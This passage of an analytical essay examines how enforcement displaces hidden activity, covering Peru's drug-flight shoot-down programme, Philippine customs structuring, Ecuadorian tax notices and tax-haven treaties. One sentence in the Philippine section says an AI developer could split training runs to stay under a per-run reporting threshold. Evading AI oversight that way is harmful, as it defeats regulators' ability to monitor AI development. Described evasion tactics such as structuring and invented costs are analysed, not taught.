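Analysts who know how much of something exists can subtract what they can account for, and the remainder is an upper limit on the hidden flow. Layne and colleagues describe estimating potential cocaine production by multiplying the area planted with coca, the leaf yield, the alkaloid content of the leaf and the efficiency of processing.

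An error in any of the four carries over in full to the production estimate and has a larger proportional effect on the remainder. If estimated production is 600 tonnes and analysts can account for 450, the remainder is 150. If the true yield is 10% higher than assumed, production is 660 tonnes and the remainder is 210, an increase of 40%. Analysts made this kind of error in Colombia. Through the 1990s they assumed that farmers grew a low-yielding variety of coca, although the US government had begun to detect a better Peruvian one as early as 1995. Later estimates of Colombian production were higher.

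The gap between production and detected flow also includes goods in storage, and finished cocaine loses less than 1% of its potency a year. The gap could therefore mean that traffickers have found a hidden route, or that they haven't found one and are waiting. Layne and colleagues suggest surveys of drug use as another check. Surveys don't require any knowledge of the routes, but they depend on people answering honestly and on reaching heavy users.

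### A second sensor

Two independent ways of watching the same activity can show how much each one misses. Imagine that cameras on a riverbank record 60 smugglers' boats in a month and drones record 40, with 20 boats in both sets. The cameras caught half of the boats that the drones saw. If they also caught half of all the boats, there were 120 in total:

estimated total = (seen by cameras × seen by drones) / seen by both = (60 × 40) / 20 = 120

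This assumes that a boat the drones detect is no more likely than any other boat to pass a camera. If both are better at detecting large boats, the overlap will be too big and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out boats that neither can detect, such as those on another river. The two cocaine counts could not serve as two sensors, because every shipment in the intelligence count was also in the fuller one. Satellite images are a better candidate for a second sensor for fishing boats that report their own positions, since the images can still show a boat whose captain has switched off its transmitter.

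### Random audits

Police usually search where they expect to find something, so their success rate is a poor guide to how many other people are offending. A random audit gives every case a known chance of inspection, including cases that look innocent. If customs officers open 500 containers chosen at random from 100,000 and find drugs in two, the best estimate is that 400 of the 100,000 contain drugs. With only two finds, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400.

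Repeating the audit before and after a restriction on flights would show whether smugglers were moving into containers, as long as the share of containers used for smuggling was high enough to measure. The inspectors must draw from a complete list and find what is hidden, but searches can fail badly. Fifteen of the imprisoned smugglers reported using sophisticated hidden compartments on boats, and some had gone through as many as five Coast Guard searches without losing their drugs. An audit also misses goods that travel outside the list, such as those on a private boat.

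### Two parties' records of one trade

Countries on both sides of a border often record legal goods that cross it. If one country records exports of 1,000 lorryloads of timber to its neighbour and the neighbour records only 700 arriving, importers may have smuggled the other 300 or declared them as something else. The gap is better evidence of displacement if it widens after a restriction, and only for the restricted goods.

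The comparison assumes that the two sides record the same thing independently and that at least one has little reason to falsify its records. Innocent gaps are common. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January is counted in different years, and goods sold through a third country may appear under different partners in the two sets of records. If the comparison uses values instead of quantities, the importer's figure may include freight and insurance that the exporter's leaves out. If a smuggler hides the timber from both customs services, neither country records it, so the comparison shows no gap.

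## What happened when Peru controlled when and where small aircraft could fly?

Peru imposed a real version of the night curfew in the earlier examples. From 1992, its air force controlled airfields in the coca-growing valleys and limited when pilots could fly. From 1995, with US radar support, it shot down planes that refused to land. Drug flights to Colombia fell sharply, and Peruvian farmers abandoned most of their coca. Over the same years, the area planted with coca grew slightly more in Colombia than it shrank in Peru. Analysts still disagree about how much of this the flight programme caused.

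### The air bridge

In the 1980s most of the world's coca grew in Peru and Bolivia, but the main cocaine laboratories were in Colombia. Peruvians turned the leaves into coca base, a semi-refined product, and small planes carried it north and brought cash back. US officials called this route the air bridge. Boswell (2019), in *A History of the Air Bridge Denial Program in Peru*, explains that the jungle had few good roads and that its navigable rivers did not flow towards the laboratories.

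Most of a shipment's journey was by air. Anthony, Crane and Hanson (2000), in *Deterrence Effects and Peru's Force-Down/Shoot-Down Policy*, traced the route from the Apurímac valley. Farmers carried coca leaves an average of 2.4 kilometres towards the nearest river, where they had water to make the leaves into base. Traffickers took the base another 15 to 25 kilometres to one of ten airfields, and a plane then flew it about 1,600 kilometres to a laboratory.

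Nobody knew how many drug flights left Peru. The U.S. Department of State reports that the United States detected just over 428 in 1994, carrying an estimated 310 tonnes. The Peruvian air force put the number at 270 a month, or more than 3,000 a year. Any estimate of the share of flights that enforcement stopped depends on which figure is closer to the truth.

### The flight controls

Peru first tried to stop the flights on the ground. Police waited at hidden airstrips to catch planes loading, blew up runways and searched passengers and cargo. According to a US Senate committee report cited by Boswell, this led traffickers to relocate and to fly mainly at night.

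President Alberto Fujimori issued Decree Law 25426 on 9 April 1992, four days after he dissolved Congress. The decree put the air force in charge of airports and airfields in the Huallaga Valley, then the main coca region, and in other drug-trafficking areas. The air force set up 16 control posts in the valley alone. Their staff checked flight plans, enforced evening curfews and timed domestic flights between airfields.

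The timing was meant to expose hidden landings. If a pilot filed a plan for a 300-kilometre trip in a plane that cruises at 200 km/h, the plane should arrive after 90 minutes. If it takes 130 minutes, the extra 40 may include a stop to load at a jungle airstrip. But Friesendorf (2005), in *Squeezing the balloon?*, reports that some trafficking planes stayed on the ground for only ten minutes, and a headwind of 20 km/h would delay this trip by the same amount. Short stops were therefore much harder to detect than long ones.

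The controls had two larger gaps. Friesendorf notes that 80 of Peru's nearly 400 airports were outside government control in the first half of the 1990s, so a pilot could avoid the posts. The air force also lacked the means to fly and fight at night in the early 1990s, so traffickers flew in the dark. A curfew could make a plane on radar suspicious, but that was of little use if no interceptor could pursue it.

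### US radar and the shoot-downs

The United States began regular surveillance of the air bridge in 1990. At first it gave Peru information about routes and flight times, mainly to help forces on the ground. Cooperation almost ended in April 1992, when Peruvian jets fired on a US military transport plane and killed one airman. The plane had been photographing drug sites. The United States suspended its surveillance but later resumed it, and in 1993 began passing Peru the positions of suspect planes in real time.

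In 1994 US government lawyers warned that this help might be a crime. American law prohibits destroying civil aircraft in service, and officials who guided a Peruvian fighter to its target could be guilty of aiding the offence. The United States stopped sharing the data on 1 May, according to a presidential memorandum reproduced by Boswell, or in April, according to the Department of State. Congress then passed a law granting immunity if the other country had procedures to protect innocent people. In December President Clinton determined that Peru met this condition.

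US support effectively resumed in Peru in March 1995. Under the new rules, if controllers could not match an aircraft's track to a flight plan, a fighter tried to radio the pilot, then fired warning shots, and could finally shoot the plane down with a senior officer's permission. The Peruvian air force caught at least eight trafficking planes that March. According to the Department of State, the air force had shot or forced down more than 38 by 2001 and seized over a dozen others on the ground.

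The programme ended when the United States suspended it after a fatal mistake on 20 April 2001. Kevin Donaldson, a missionary pilot, was flying a family home along the Amazon in a floatplane. Two days earlier he had told the Iquitos control tower about his round trip, but he took off for the return leg without reporting to the nearest control centre, so no flight plan was active. His radio was also on a different band from the one the air force was using to call him. A US surveillance plane operated by the CIA detected him at about 9.40 am, and a Peruvian jet later opened fire, killing Veronica Bowers and her baby daughter.

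The accident illustrates why a missing flight plan is weak evidence of smuggling. Peruvian police and airmen checked and released hundreds of aircraft every year, far more than they shot or forced down. The Department of State says it knew of no earlier case of mistaken identity or innocent deaths. But Friesendorf reports that in July 1991, before the decree, the air force shot down a civilian plane unconnected with smuggling, killing 17 passengers.

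### How could a few interceptors stop most of the traffic?

Anthony and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation, wrote their study for the US Department of Defense. They wanted to explain how a few Peruvian fighters had stopped most of the flights. They used US embassy records of flights and interceptions, satellite surveys of coca fields, and coca prices in Peru. They also used confidential interviews with 112 former drug smugglers in US prisons, who had said what risk of capture would make them quit.

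From these answers they built a model with a threshold. Below a certain chance of interception, smugglers ignore the danger and all of them carry on. Above it,

share still willing to fly = (threshold / chance of interception)^1.03

The exponent is so close to 1 that a rough calculation can ignore it. If the threshold is 2% and the air force intercepts 10% of flights, about 20 of every 100 smugglers keep flying and the other 80 give up. Of the 20 who fly, two are caught and 18 get through.

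The threshold is lower when the penalty is harsher. Anthony and colleagues estimated it at about 30% for drug owners who stand to lose only their cargo, between 2% and 5% for smugglers who expect prison, and 1.2% for smugglers who risk being shot down. Their model predicts that most of the deterrence comes soon after the threshold, whereas in the earlier example of smugglers with evenly spread gains, each extra point of risk deterred the same number of people.

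The study's main finding is that from March to November 1995 Peru intercepted an average of 13% of trafficking flights and deterred another 64%. If 64 of every 100 potential flights never took place, 36 planes flew, of which about 5 were intercepted and 31 got through. The study also reports that interceptions amounted to somewhat more than 3% of potential flights. These figures do not quite agree, because the 3% and 13% together imply that only about a quarter of potential flights took place, rather than 36%.

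The model's fit to the Peruvian data is weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks. Anthony and colleagues calculated the chance of interception by dividing interceptions by flights, and they found that Peru made a nearly constant number of interceptions each month whenever it had US radar support. When interceptions are constant, any fall in traffic will follow the model's curve, whatever its cause. Suppose there are 100 potential flights a month and the air force always catches two planes. If all 100 fly, the chance of interception is 2%. If only 20 fly, it is 10%, and the model with a 2% threshold predicts that exactly 20 will fly. That prediction would be just as accurate if the other 80 pilots had stayed at home because a fungus had killed the coca.

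Comparing operations gives better evidence. In 1993 and early 1994, Peru had US radar support, but the rules tightly restricted lethal force because of the attack on the US transport plane. Traffickers kept flying, even though Peru intercepted a share of flights that, by the study's estimate, would have deterred them if the consequences had been lethal. Pilots also demanded much more money once they could be killed. The fee for flying 500 kilograms rose from less than $20,000 when nobody opposed the flights to about $60,000 in 1993–94 and $200,000 or more under the shoot-down policy. Per kilogram, it rose from $40 to $400 overall.

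Even the number of planes shot down over Peru is disputed. Friesendorf reports that estimates given at a 1994 congressional hearing ranged from 0 to 31. In January 1996 the US military claimed 27 for one operation, but three months later the defense secretary said that only 12 planes had been intercepted or shot down. Friesendorf adds that scholars have accused IDA of deciding the conclusions of its drug studies in advance, but he still accepts its study of this programme as support for the view that the programme deterred some flights.

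### Did the base travel another way?

Anthony and colleagues could not observe deterred flights directly, so they estimated how much base Peru could have produced for transport to Colombia and subtracted the amount that planes had carried. They counted the difference as intercepted or deterred. They corrected for undetected flights, local consumption and other forms of transport, among more than 20 sources of uncertainty. But if they underestimated how much base went by river, some of what they counted as deterrence was displacement to river transport.

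They called the difficulty of telling the two apart the "interdictor's dilemma". To resolve it, they looked at the price farmers were paid for coca base, which should not fall much if traffickers have another cheap way to Colombia.

Instead, the price fell by 75% in four months in 1995. Base had sold for three times its production cost, and now sold for two-thirds of it. By April, farmers had a glut they could not sell. Anthony and colleagues estimated that most farmers would abandon their fields at about $250 a kilogram, unless they expected prices to recover soon. Friesendorf reports that the price in the Upper Huallaga Valley fell from $850 in January 1995 to $100 in September.

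The fall in the price of coca in Peru is strong evidence that other routes could not quickly replace the air bridge, but weaker evidence that the trade as a whole shrank. Peruvian farmers would have seen the same fall whether their buyers had gone out of business or started buying coca in Colombia.

The three earlier operations each cut the price of base by 30% to 50% within three months, even though most traffickers kept flying. Higher pilots' fees and bribes left less money for farmers. Judged only by the number of flights, the operations would have seemed to achieve almost nothing.

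Anthony and colleagues report that prices had recovered by late 1999, when farmers had abandoned two-thirds of their coca and the remaining transport, much of it to new markets, could handle what was left. The recovery took more than four years, so anyone evaluating the restriction at the end of 1995 would have seen the old route collapse but little of what replaced it.

### New routes and new fields

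Friesendorf describes several ways traffickers adapted. Some sent base by river, along main roads and jungle paths, or by sea, but these routes were slow and expensive, and exposed the cargo to bandits and police. He thinks it more likely that most traffickers kept using planes but changed their routes. Some flew along the coast to avoid the Ecuadorian jungle, while others crossed Brazil, where radar coverage was thinner. The US Drug Enforcement Administration reported in 1996 that traffickers were taking base by land or river to hidden airstrips near the borders of Peru, Brazil and Colombia, then flying it out.

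More of the processing also moved to the countries that grew the coca. Colombians taught Peruvians to make coca paste and run laboratories, and Bolivia began to produce significant amounts of finished cocaine. Peruvians and Bolivians who could make cocaine no longer needed Colombian laboratories or flights to reach them. Cocaine made up 9% of the coca products that authorities seized in Bolivia in 1994 and 61% in 1995, but seizures reflect where the police look, so production may have grown much more slowly.

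The largest change was in where farmers grew coca. Friesendorf gives these US government estimates, in hectares:

| Year | Peru | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 115,300 | 50,900 |
| 1997 | 68,800 | 79,500 |
| 1998 | 51,000 | 101,800 |
| 1999 | 38,700 | 122,500 |
| 2000 | 34,100 | 136,200 |

Between 1995 and 2000, the area under coca fell by 81,200 hectares in Peru and rose by 85,300 hectares in Colombia. If the flight programme had caused both changes, the displacement share would be 105%, and the fall in Peru would have brought no net reduction in coca growing.

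But cultivation in Colombia was already growing by about 11% a year from 1992 to 1995, and at that rate would have reached roughly 86,000 hectares by 2000. Counting only the other 50,000 hectares would reduce the share to about 62%. This adjustment is crude. Traffickers may have started planting in Colombia before 1995 because of the earlier air operations, in which case the adjustment removes too much. It also still assumes that the programme caused all of Peru's losses. Hectares are also an imperfect measure, because yields differed between regions and rose in the late 1990s.

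The Department of State calls the fall in Peruvian coca a direct result of breaking the air bridge, and Anthony and colleagues treat it as proof that interception can shrink the trade. Both could be right about Peru, whose government might reasonably count each abandoned field as a success. But a US official who wanted less cocaine would also have to count the new fields in Colombia. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that Colombian growers had replaced the lost Peruvian supply, but they expected the new fields to be easier to cut off because they were closer together.

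The two studies also differ on the effects on American consumers. Anthony and colleagues found that US street prices rose by 40% about five months after the Peruvian collapse and stayed high for several months. They also found a lasting fall of about 15% in purity and in the share of workers who tested positive for cocaine. Friesendorf says that prices, purity and consumption were fairly stable over the second half of the decade. A temporary price rise could fit both accounts, but a lasting fall in purity is harder to reconcile with Friesendorf's.

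Moving the farms evaded the controls more completely than changing the route. A trafficker who sends coca base through Brazil still has to cross a border, where better radar might detect him. If he buys coca near his own laboratory, he no longer needs the international flight that Peru and the United States had learned to monitor.

### What else moved the coca?

Several other things changed at the same time. A fungus appeared in Peru in 1991 and soon destroyed an estimated 30% of the coca in the Upper Huallaga Valley. Growers moved to other Peruvian valleys, which may have made flights longer and riskier, and some traffickers may have turned to Colombia for a more reliable supply. In 1992, Peru captured the leader of the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group. The government had avoided destroying coca for fear of driving farmers to the guerrillas, but in the second half of the 1990s it destroyed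 tens of thousands of hectares. An improving economy gave farmers better alternatives to coca.

Colombian police killed the head of the Medellín cartel in 1993, and authorities arrested leaders of the rival Cali cartel in 1995. Many of the smaller groups that took over had no planes to send to Peru, so they paid or threatened Colombian peasants to grow coca. Guerrillas and paramilitaries controlled growing areas that the government could not reach. These changes could have moved cultivation to Colombia even if Peru had never fired at a plane.

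Friesendorf therefore objects to the popular comparison of the drug trade to a balloon, in which squeezing one part pushes air into another. The comparison seems to fit the figures, since the total area of coca stayed at around 200,000 hectares a year from 1992 to 2002. But it assumes that a single squeeze causes all the movement, when South American governments were applying pressure in several places at once and some of the movement had nothing to do with enforcement. It also leaves out how the activity moves. Colombia had poor farmers, armed groups that protected coca fields, and traffickers who needed a local supply. Without them, pressure on Peru might have had a different result.

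He concludes that the air programme was a necessary but not sufficient cause of the displacement. Some coca would probably have moved anyway, but more slowly and in smaller amounts. He points out that the fungus and the destruction of fields reduced the supply of leaves, which should have raised prices. The 1995 price collapse must therefore have come from a fall in demand. The air programme could explain that fall, although the Cali arrests probably contributed.

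The best test of the programme's effect on flights was an unplanned pause in the shoot-downs, which began in late November 1995 and lasted over a month. Drug flights reportedly rose sharply during the pause. The fungus, the Peruvian economy and the structure of the Colombian cartels could not have changed that quickly, so the rise supports the view that fear of being shot down had been keeping pilots away from the route. It is much weaker evidence about why farmers in Colombia planted coca, since the planting happened over years.

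### What did the curfew do?

The curfew's effect cannot be separated from that of the shoot-downs, because the same decree introduced the flight controls and made it possible for the air force to fire on planes that disobeyed. The decree also took effect just before the United States suspended its surveillance, so the best source of data on flights was lost just as the controls began. Anthony and colleagues divided the decade into periods based on changes in US support and military operations, and did not estimate the curfew's effect.

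The order of events suggests that the curfew did little without a credible threat to planes in flight. Peru introduced the controls in 1992, but planes still carried essentially all the available base to Colombia in 1993 and early 1994. The collapse came only when the shoot-down policy began in 1995.

The hours smugglers chose also suggest that they feared interceptors more than a ban on flying. Friesendorf cites reports that when the United States stopped sharing its radar data in 1994, traffickers began to make more flights, fly by day and spend longer on the ground. If those reports are right, many of them had been flying at night, despite the curfew, to avoid interceptors, and had less reason to do so once that danger receded.

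The curfew may still have helped by keeping lawful pilots on the ground, which would have made the remaining planes easier to identify and so made the threat of interception more credible after 1995. It may also have stopped some pilots from mixing drug runs with legal work. Measuring these effects would require counts of flights by hour, or a comparison between similar valleys with and without control posts.

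### After 2001

The programme had already slowed before the missionaries' plane was hit. In 1998 the United States moved surveillance aircraft from Peru to Colombia, believing that it had largely destroyed the air bridge. In 2001 the Department of State still described planes as one of traffickers' preferred ways of moving large shipments of drugs and cash.

Colombia restarted its own interception programme in August 2003 with US support. Friesendorf reports that the US Government Accountability Office found mixed results two years later. The two countries signed another agreement on intercepting drug flights in 2012. By 2019, according to Boswell, Peru was also taking steps to resume interceptions.

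## Do people change channels when a transaction must be declared or recorded?

Peru's air force could only guess how many flights it missed. Tax and customs authorities have more evidence, because people who cheat them still leave invoices, bank balances and property deeds. Some of these records cover both the channel people leave and the one they move to. Several reforms also applied to only some countries or companies, so researchers have a comparison group, which they lacked for the air bridge. Most of the displacement shares in these studies are high.

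### Philippine imports

In the Philippine customs reform that Yang studied, the government paid private firms to inspect imports before they left their country of origin. The inspectors checked each shipment's value and tariff class, which importers might otherwise misstate to save duty. From November 1989 to February 1992, the rule covered goods from only nine Asian countries and territories, including Japan and Hong Kong. It exempted any shipment declared at less than $5,000. Importers exploited the exemption by splitting large shipments into batches, or by understating the value of shipments worth slightly more than that. Such splitting is called structuring, and an AI developer could try it too if a reporting threshold applied to each training run separately.

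The government lowered the threshold to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November, both times without warning. At first importers made their shipments smaller. The share of imports from the nine countries in shipments declared at between $500 and $2,500 rose sharply between May and November, then fell as sharply once the threshold dropped again. Imports from other countries, which needed no inspection at any value, showed no such pattern.

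Few importers tried to get their shipments below $500. A $20,000 consignment needs five batches to keep each under $5,000, but 41 to keep each under $500, and every batch has its own packaging, freight and paperwork. Importers turned instead to export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could bring in materials without paying duty or having them inspected. Local informants told Yang that some of these goods were then sold on the domestic market.

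| Share of imports by value | November 1989 to April 1990 | November 1990 to February 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine inspected countries: shipments of $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| Nine inspected countries: shipments to zones | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Other countries: shipments of $500 to $5,000 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Other countries: shipments to zones | 5.2% | 5.7% |

Comparing the two groups within each type of product, Yang's regressions show that targeted shipments fell by 1.7% of all imports from the nine countries, while zone shipments rose by 2.7% of those imports. That is a displacement share of 159%, but the figure is imprecise. Yang's estimate for all the observed methods together is a rise of 1% of imports, with a margin of error from a fall of about 1.5% to a rise of about 3.5%. The data would not capture other ways of avoiding duty, such as landing goods away from any customs post.

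A share above 100% may look odd, but Yang's model allows for it. Suppose an importer owes 100 in duty and can evade any fraction s of it. Evasion has a fixed cost F, and a further cost that grows faster than the amount evaded, because large-scale fraud is harder to hide:

net gain = 100 × s − c × s² − F

Suppose, with invented numbers, that splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a c of 100. The importer's best choice is to evade 50% of the duty, for a net gain of 25. Using a zone costs 20 to set up, but c is only 62.5 because customs officers have little reason to look closely at duty-free goods. There he would evade 80% and gain 20, so he prefers splitting. A lower threshold then doubles the c for splitting to 200. If he kept splitting, he would evade 25% and gain 12.5. He therefore moves to the zone, where he gains 20 and evades 80% of his duty instead of 50%, which makes the displacement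 share 160%.

In the earlier example, each smuggler sent one shipment whichever route he used. The importer can also adjust how much he evades, and the reform made it worth paying for a better method.

High-tariff goods moved to the zones more than low-tariff goods did. A wish to avoid inspection delays would not explain this difference, because the delay is the same for both. If importers had moved only to avoid the delay, the treasury would have lost no revenue. For paper products, a tariff 10 percentage points higher would have moved an additional 1.6% of imports out of the targeted range and another 1.6% into the zones. Some of this movement may have been legal, because a manufacturer that relocated to a zone no longer owed duty on its materials, but the government still lost the revenue.

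Yang estimates that the lower threshold raised an extra $21.9 million in duty over 15 months, while the shift to the zones lost $33.3 million. The new inspections cost another $28 million. Each inspection cost at least $225, but at the average tariff of 17.8% the duty on a $1,000 shipment was only $178, so many inspections would have lost money even if nobody had changed channels. After small savings on other inspection fees, the reform left the government $36.8 million worse off.

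### Company accounts in Ecuador

A company pays tax on its profit, so it can reduce its bill by understating revenue or overstating costs. Ecuador's tax authority had good information about revenue. Companies had to list what they bought from each supplier, and the authority could add up these lists to work out the least each supplier must have sold. It also had card payment and customs records. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less revenue than these records showed, and asked them to correct old tax returns.

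In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) compared the companies' returns before and after the notices. They had no separate control group, but companies that received no notice rarely amended an old return, so it is reasonable to attribute the amendments to the notices. The sales had all taken place years before, so the companies could change only what they reported.

Companies that adjusted their reported revenue after being told the size of the gap raised it by 93 cents per dollar of that gap. Across all three rounds of notices, companies that adjusted also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue they reported. If hidden revenue is the monitored channel and extra costs are the new one, the displacement share is 96%.

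The tax authority's template notice describes a company that declared $190,500 when other records showed $255,300, a gap of $64,800. A typical company that adjusted would have added about $60,000 of revenue and $57,600 of costs, so its profit would have risen by $2,400. Ecuadorian companies gave 15% of profit to their employees and paid 25% tax on the rest, so the government would have gained about $510. Without the extra costs, the government would have gained $12,750.

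Companies most often reported the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", a line that is hard to check. This suggests that they invented some of the costs, but the costs could also have been real. Carrillo and colleagues found that 26% of all company returns reported lower costs than the authority's own records showed. They attribute this to the authority choosing companies to audit based on low profit relative to revenue. A company that wanted to hide profit therefore had a reason to look small by leaving out costs as well as revenue.

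A hypothetical company with revenue of 1,000 and costs of 800 wants to declare a profit of 50 instead of 200. At first it declares revenue of 50 and no costs. When the authority shows that it knows about 600 of revenue, the company declares 600 and adds costs of 550. An auditor could check every receipt and find nothing false, but the company is still hiding 150 of profit because the authority does not know about the other 400 of revenue.

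Carrillo and colleagues doubt that the companies had made honest mistakes and were correcting them, partly because 28% of the notified companies had originally declared no revenue and more than half of the gaps were larger than $50,000. Companies with large gaps offset their new revenue with costs just as fully as those with small ones.

Companies' responses also depended on how much the authority disclosed. In the first round, it told companies that there was a gap but not how big it was. Of those that amended their returns, 6% matched the revenue in the authority's records exactly, and companies that adjusted added 36 cents per dollar of the gap. In the later rounds, when the notice gave the revenue figure, 36% matched it exactly. Disclosing the figure increased declared revenue, but it also revealed to companies how much the authority knew about their sales. The records missed most cash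 sales to consumers, so a company that matched the figure exactly was probably still hiding some revenue.

Only 11% to 19% of companies amended their returns, depending on the round. Some emails never arrived, and the authority had little power to enforce its request, because Ecuadorian law required it to deliver a written notice in person before it could prosecute a company for failing to amend. The 96% therefore describes only the minority that amended. The rest could safely ignore the notice, so they had no need to change channel.

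### Deposits in tax havens

In 2009 one of the richest people in France and her wealth manager were secretly taped discussing two undeclared Swiss bank accounts worth $160 million. France and Switzerland had just agreed to exchange bank information. The manager thought it was too risky either to leave the money in Switzerland or to bring it back to France. He suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had such an agreement with France. The money went back to France only after newspapers had published the tapes.

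*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) opens with this story and then tests whether other account holders reasoned the same way. In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, while a complete network would have needed about 11,000. Almost a third of those signed were with other havens, which did not help the countries losing tax.

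The treaties also gave governments fairly limited information. French officials had to name a taxpayer and show grounds for suspicion, so they could not ask Switzerland for a list of French account holders. The United States made only 894 requests under its treaties from 2006 to 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Johannesen and Zucman used confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, on the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 tax havens. They compared country-haven pairs that signed a treaty with those that did not, from late 2003 to mid-2011. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Companies that were not evading tax owned some of these deposits. If tax evaders owned about half, as the limited evidence suggests, their deposits fell by about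 22%.

The money went to other havens. Each further treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with it, and had no detectable effect on deposits in havens that did. Some havens also withheld tax on interest paid to EU residents under a European Union directive. The treaties moved money only to havens outside that scheme, where deposits rose by 1.8% per treaty. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion between 2007 and 2011, but deposits fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met international standards, and rose by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two.

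These estimates give a rough displacement share. Suppose French residents hold €100 million in havens, €10 million of it in one that now signs a treaty with France. In a version of the analysis that allows for shifting between havens, deposits in that haven fall by about 14%, or €1.4 million. Deposits in the others rise by an average of 1.2%, or €1.1 million in total, so the share is close to 80%. This figure could be quite inaccurate, because the estimates are averages across pairs of very different sizes.

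To check that treaties caused the fall, Johannesen and Zucman looked at deposits that banks hold with one another, which play no part in personal tax evasion. Treaties had no effect on these deposits. The evidence that money shifted elsewhere is weaker. When they controlled for any other year-to-year changes in each country and each haven, they still found a fall in deposits covered by a treaty but could no longer detect the rise elsewhere.

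Some account holders might also have left their money where it was and started declaring it, which would not show up in deposits. Switzerland published how much interest EU residents earned there and how much of it they declared at home, which allows a partial check. French residents declared about 10% in 2011. The declared share was rising across the EU, but no faster in countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland than in those that hadn't. Declarations may have risen more in other havens, for which no such figures exist.

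The statistics also don't identify the true owners of deposits held through shell companies. If a French resident owns a Panamanian company with a Swiss bank account, the statistics assign the money to Panama. Deposits registered to havens made up almost a quarter of the total. The treaties still allowed France to ask Switzerland who owned such a company, and these deposits fell strongly as Switzerland and other banking havens signed treaties. Under Johannesen and Zucman's assumptions, a French-Swiss treaty would cut French money held in Switzerland through shell companies by 45%. Evaders who used shell companies may therefore have responded more than the 11% suggests, but the statistics don't record where their money went.

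### From bank accounts to houses

In 2014, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, designed a much broader rule, the Common Reporting Standard. Banks in participating countries report foreign customers' accounts every year, and governments automatically share the information with each other. More than 100 countries were taking part by 2022, which makes moving money to another haven less useful. The standard also covers accounts held through companies, so setting up a new shell company is less useful too. But it covers only financial assets, so if someone sells shares and buys a house in London, the house isn't reported under it.

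Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, looked for this switch in the British Land Registry, which records every property that a foreign company buys in England and Wales. Companies in tax havens make about 90% of these purchases. The registry names the company but not the person behind it, so the researchers could not directly see whether the new reporting rule affected that person.

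They worked around this with the Panama Papers and other leaked files from offshore firms, which showed that companies in some havens mostly belonged to people from countries that adopted the standard, while companies in other havens did not. Purchases from the two groups of havens had followed similar paths for 14 years, but after 2014 purchases from the first group rose sharply relative to the second. The UK had been reducing the tax advantages of owning property through a company since 2012, but that should have affected buyers from both groups.

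The leaks also identified the owner in almost 4% of transactions. Owners from countries that adopted the standard increased their purchases more than other owners did, which supports the explanation that reporting drove the change. Many of the identified owners were British residents, so some of the apparent foreign investment in British property was domestic money routed through other countries.

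Bomare and Le Guern Herry estimate that between £16 billion and £19 billion moved into property in England and Wales from 2013 to 2016 because of the standard. The registry gave a price for only 36% of purchases, so they predicted the rest from each property's type, location and date of sale. They then scaled the result up to the whole world and compared it with other researchers' estimates of how much financial wealth had left havens because of automatic reporting. On that basis, 24% to 27% of that wealth went into property. The global figure is much less certain than the British figure, because the UK is unusually attractive to foreign buyers and the study measured purchases nowhere else.

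A second study cited in the paper, by De Simone and colleagues, found similar evidence. After an earlier American law made foreign banks report on US customers, house prices rose more in markets open to foreign buyers than in markets that restricted them. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2025), in *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate*, again conclude that offshore investors replaced financial assets with British property. According to *The End of Londongrad* (2025), property deals rarely receive the same scrutiny as financial ones, and an offshore shell company is often enough to keep the owner anonymous.

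Some owners of the other 73% to 76% of the money came forward under amnesties and brought it home. Others kept theirs hidden by moving it to the United States, which had not joined the standard, or by using trusts. Some bought citizenship in another country, which can make a bank report their accounts to the wrong government. About a quarter is therefore the share displaced to one substitute, and the share displaced to all substitutes must be higher.

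### Why the shares differ

| Rule | What people moved away from | What they moved to | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine inspection of smaller shipments | Shipments of $500 to $5,000 | Export processing zones | 159% |
| Ecuadorian notices about revenue | Understated revenue | Higher reported costs | 96%, among companies that adjusted |
| Information treaties with tax havens | Deposits in havens with a treaty | Deposits in havens without one | Roughly 80% |
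| Automatic reporting of accounts | Financial assets in havens | Property | 24% to 27%, counting property alone |

The three highest shares come from rules that left the closest substitute uncovered. The Philippine government exempted the zones from inspection to encourage investment. Ecuador could check only part of companies' costs. The G20 required only 12 treaties from each haven, so an account holder could move money from Guernsey to Cyprus and still have an ordinary bank account.

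Automatic reporting covered most of those other bank accounts, so evaders who wanted to stay hidden had to hold their money in a less convenient form. A house is slow to sell, and in England a buyer could owe up to 15% of the price in purchase tax, which probably helps explain why only about a quarter of the money (24% to 27%) went into property. It is risky to compare this share with the treaties' 80%, because the 80% covers every haven in the data and this share covers only one type of asset.

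The haven study offers a cleaner test because it compares the same depositors' choices among similar accounts. Treaties pushed money into havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country. The study detected no such shift into havens that had one. Johannesen and Zucman therefore recommend a single agreement that covers every haven. Bomare and Le Guern Herry propose extending automatic reporting to all types of asset, which would first require property registers that record each building's real owner.

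The choice between hiding and complying also depends on what compliance costs. Around 2014, the number of people who came forward under amnesties rose more, relative to earlier years, in Norway, which charged them no penalty, than in the UK, which did. The penalties may not fully explain the difference, because British evaders could also easily turn to the property market instead. Still, a government that makes a hidden channel riskier may see less displacement if it also makes coming forward cheaper.

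A low displacement share can reflect weak enforcement. If most of Ecuador's companies ignored a notice because they expected no punishment, they had no reason to shift their evasion elsewhere. If the tax authority had forced all of them to correct their revenue while still checking few of their costs, many more would probably have inflated those costs.

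## Do people move when only certain places or hours are watched?

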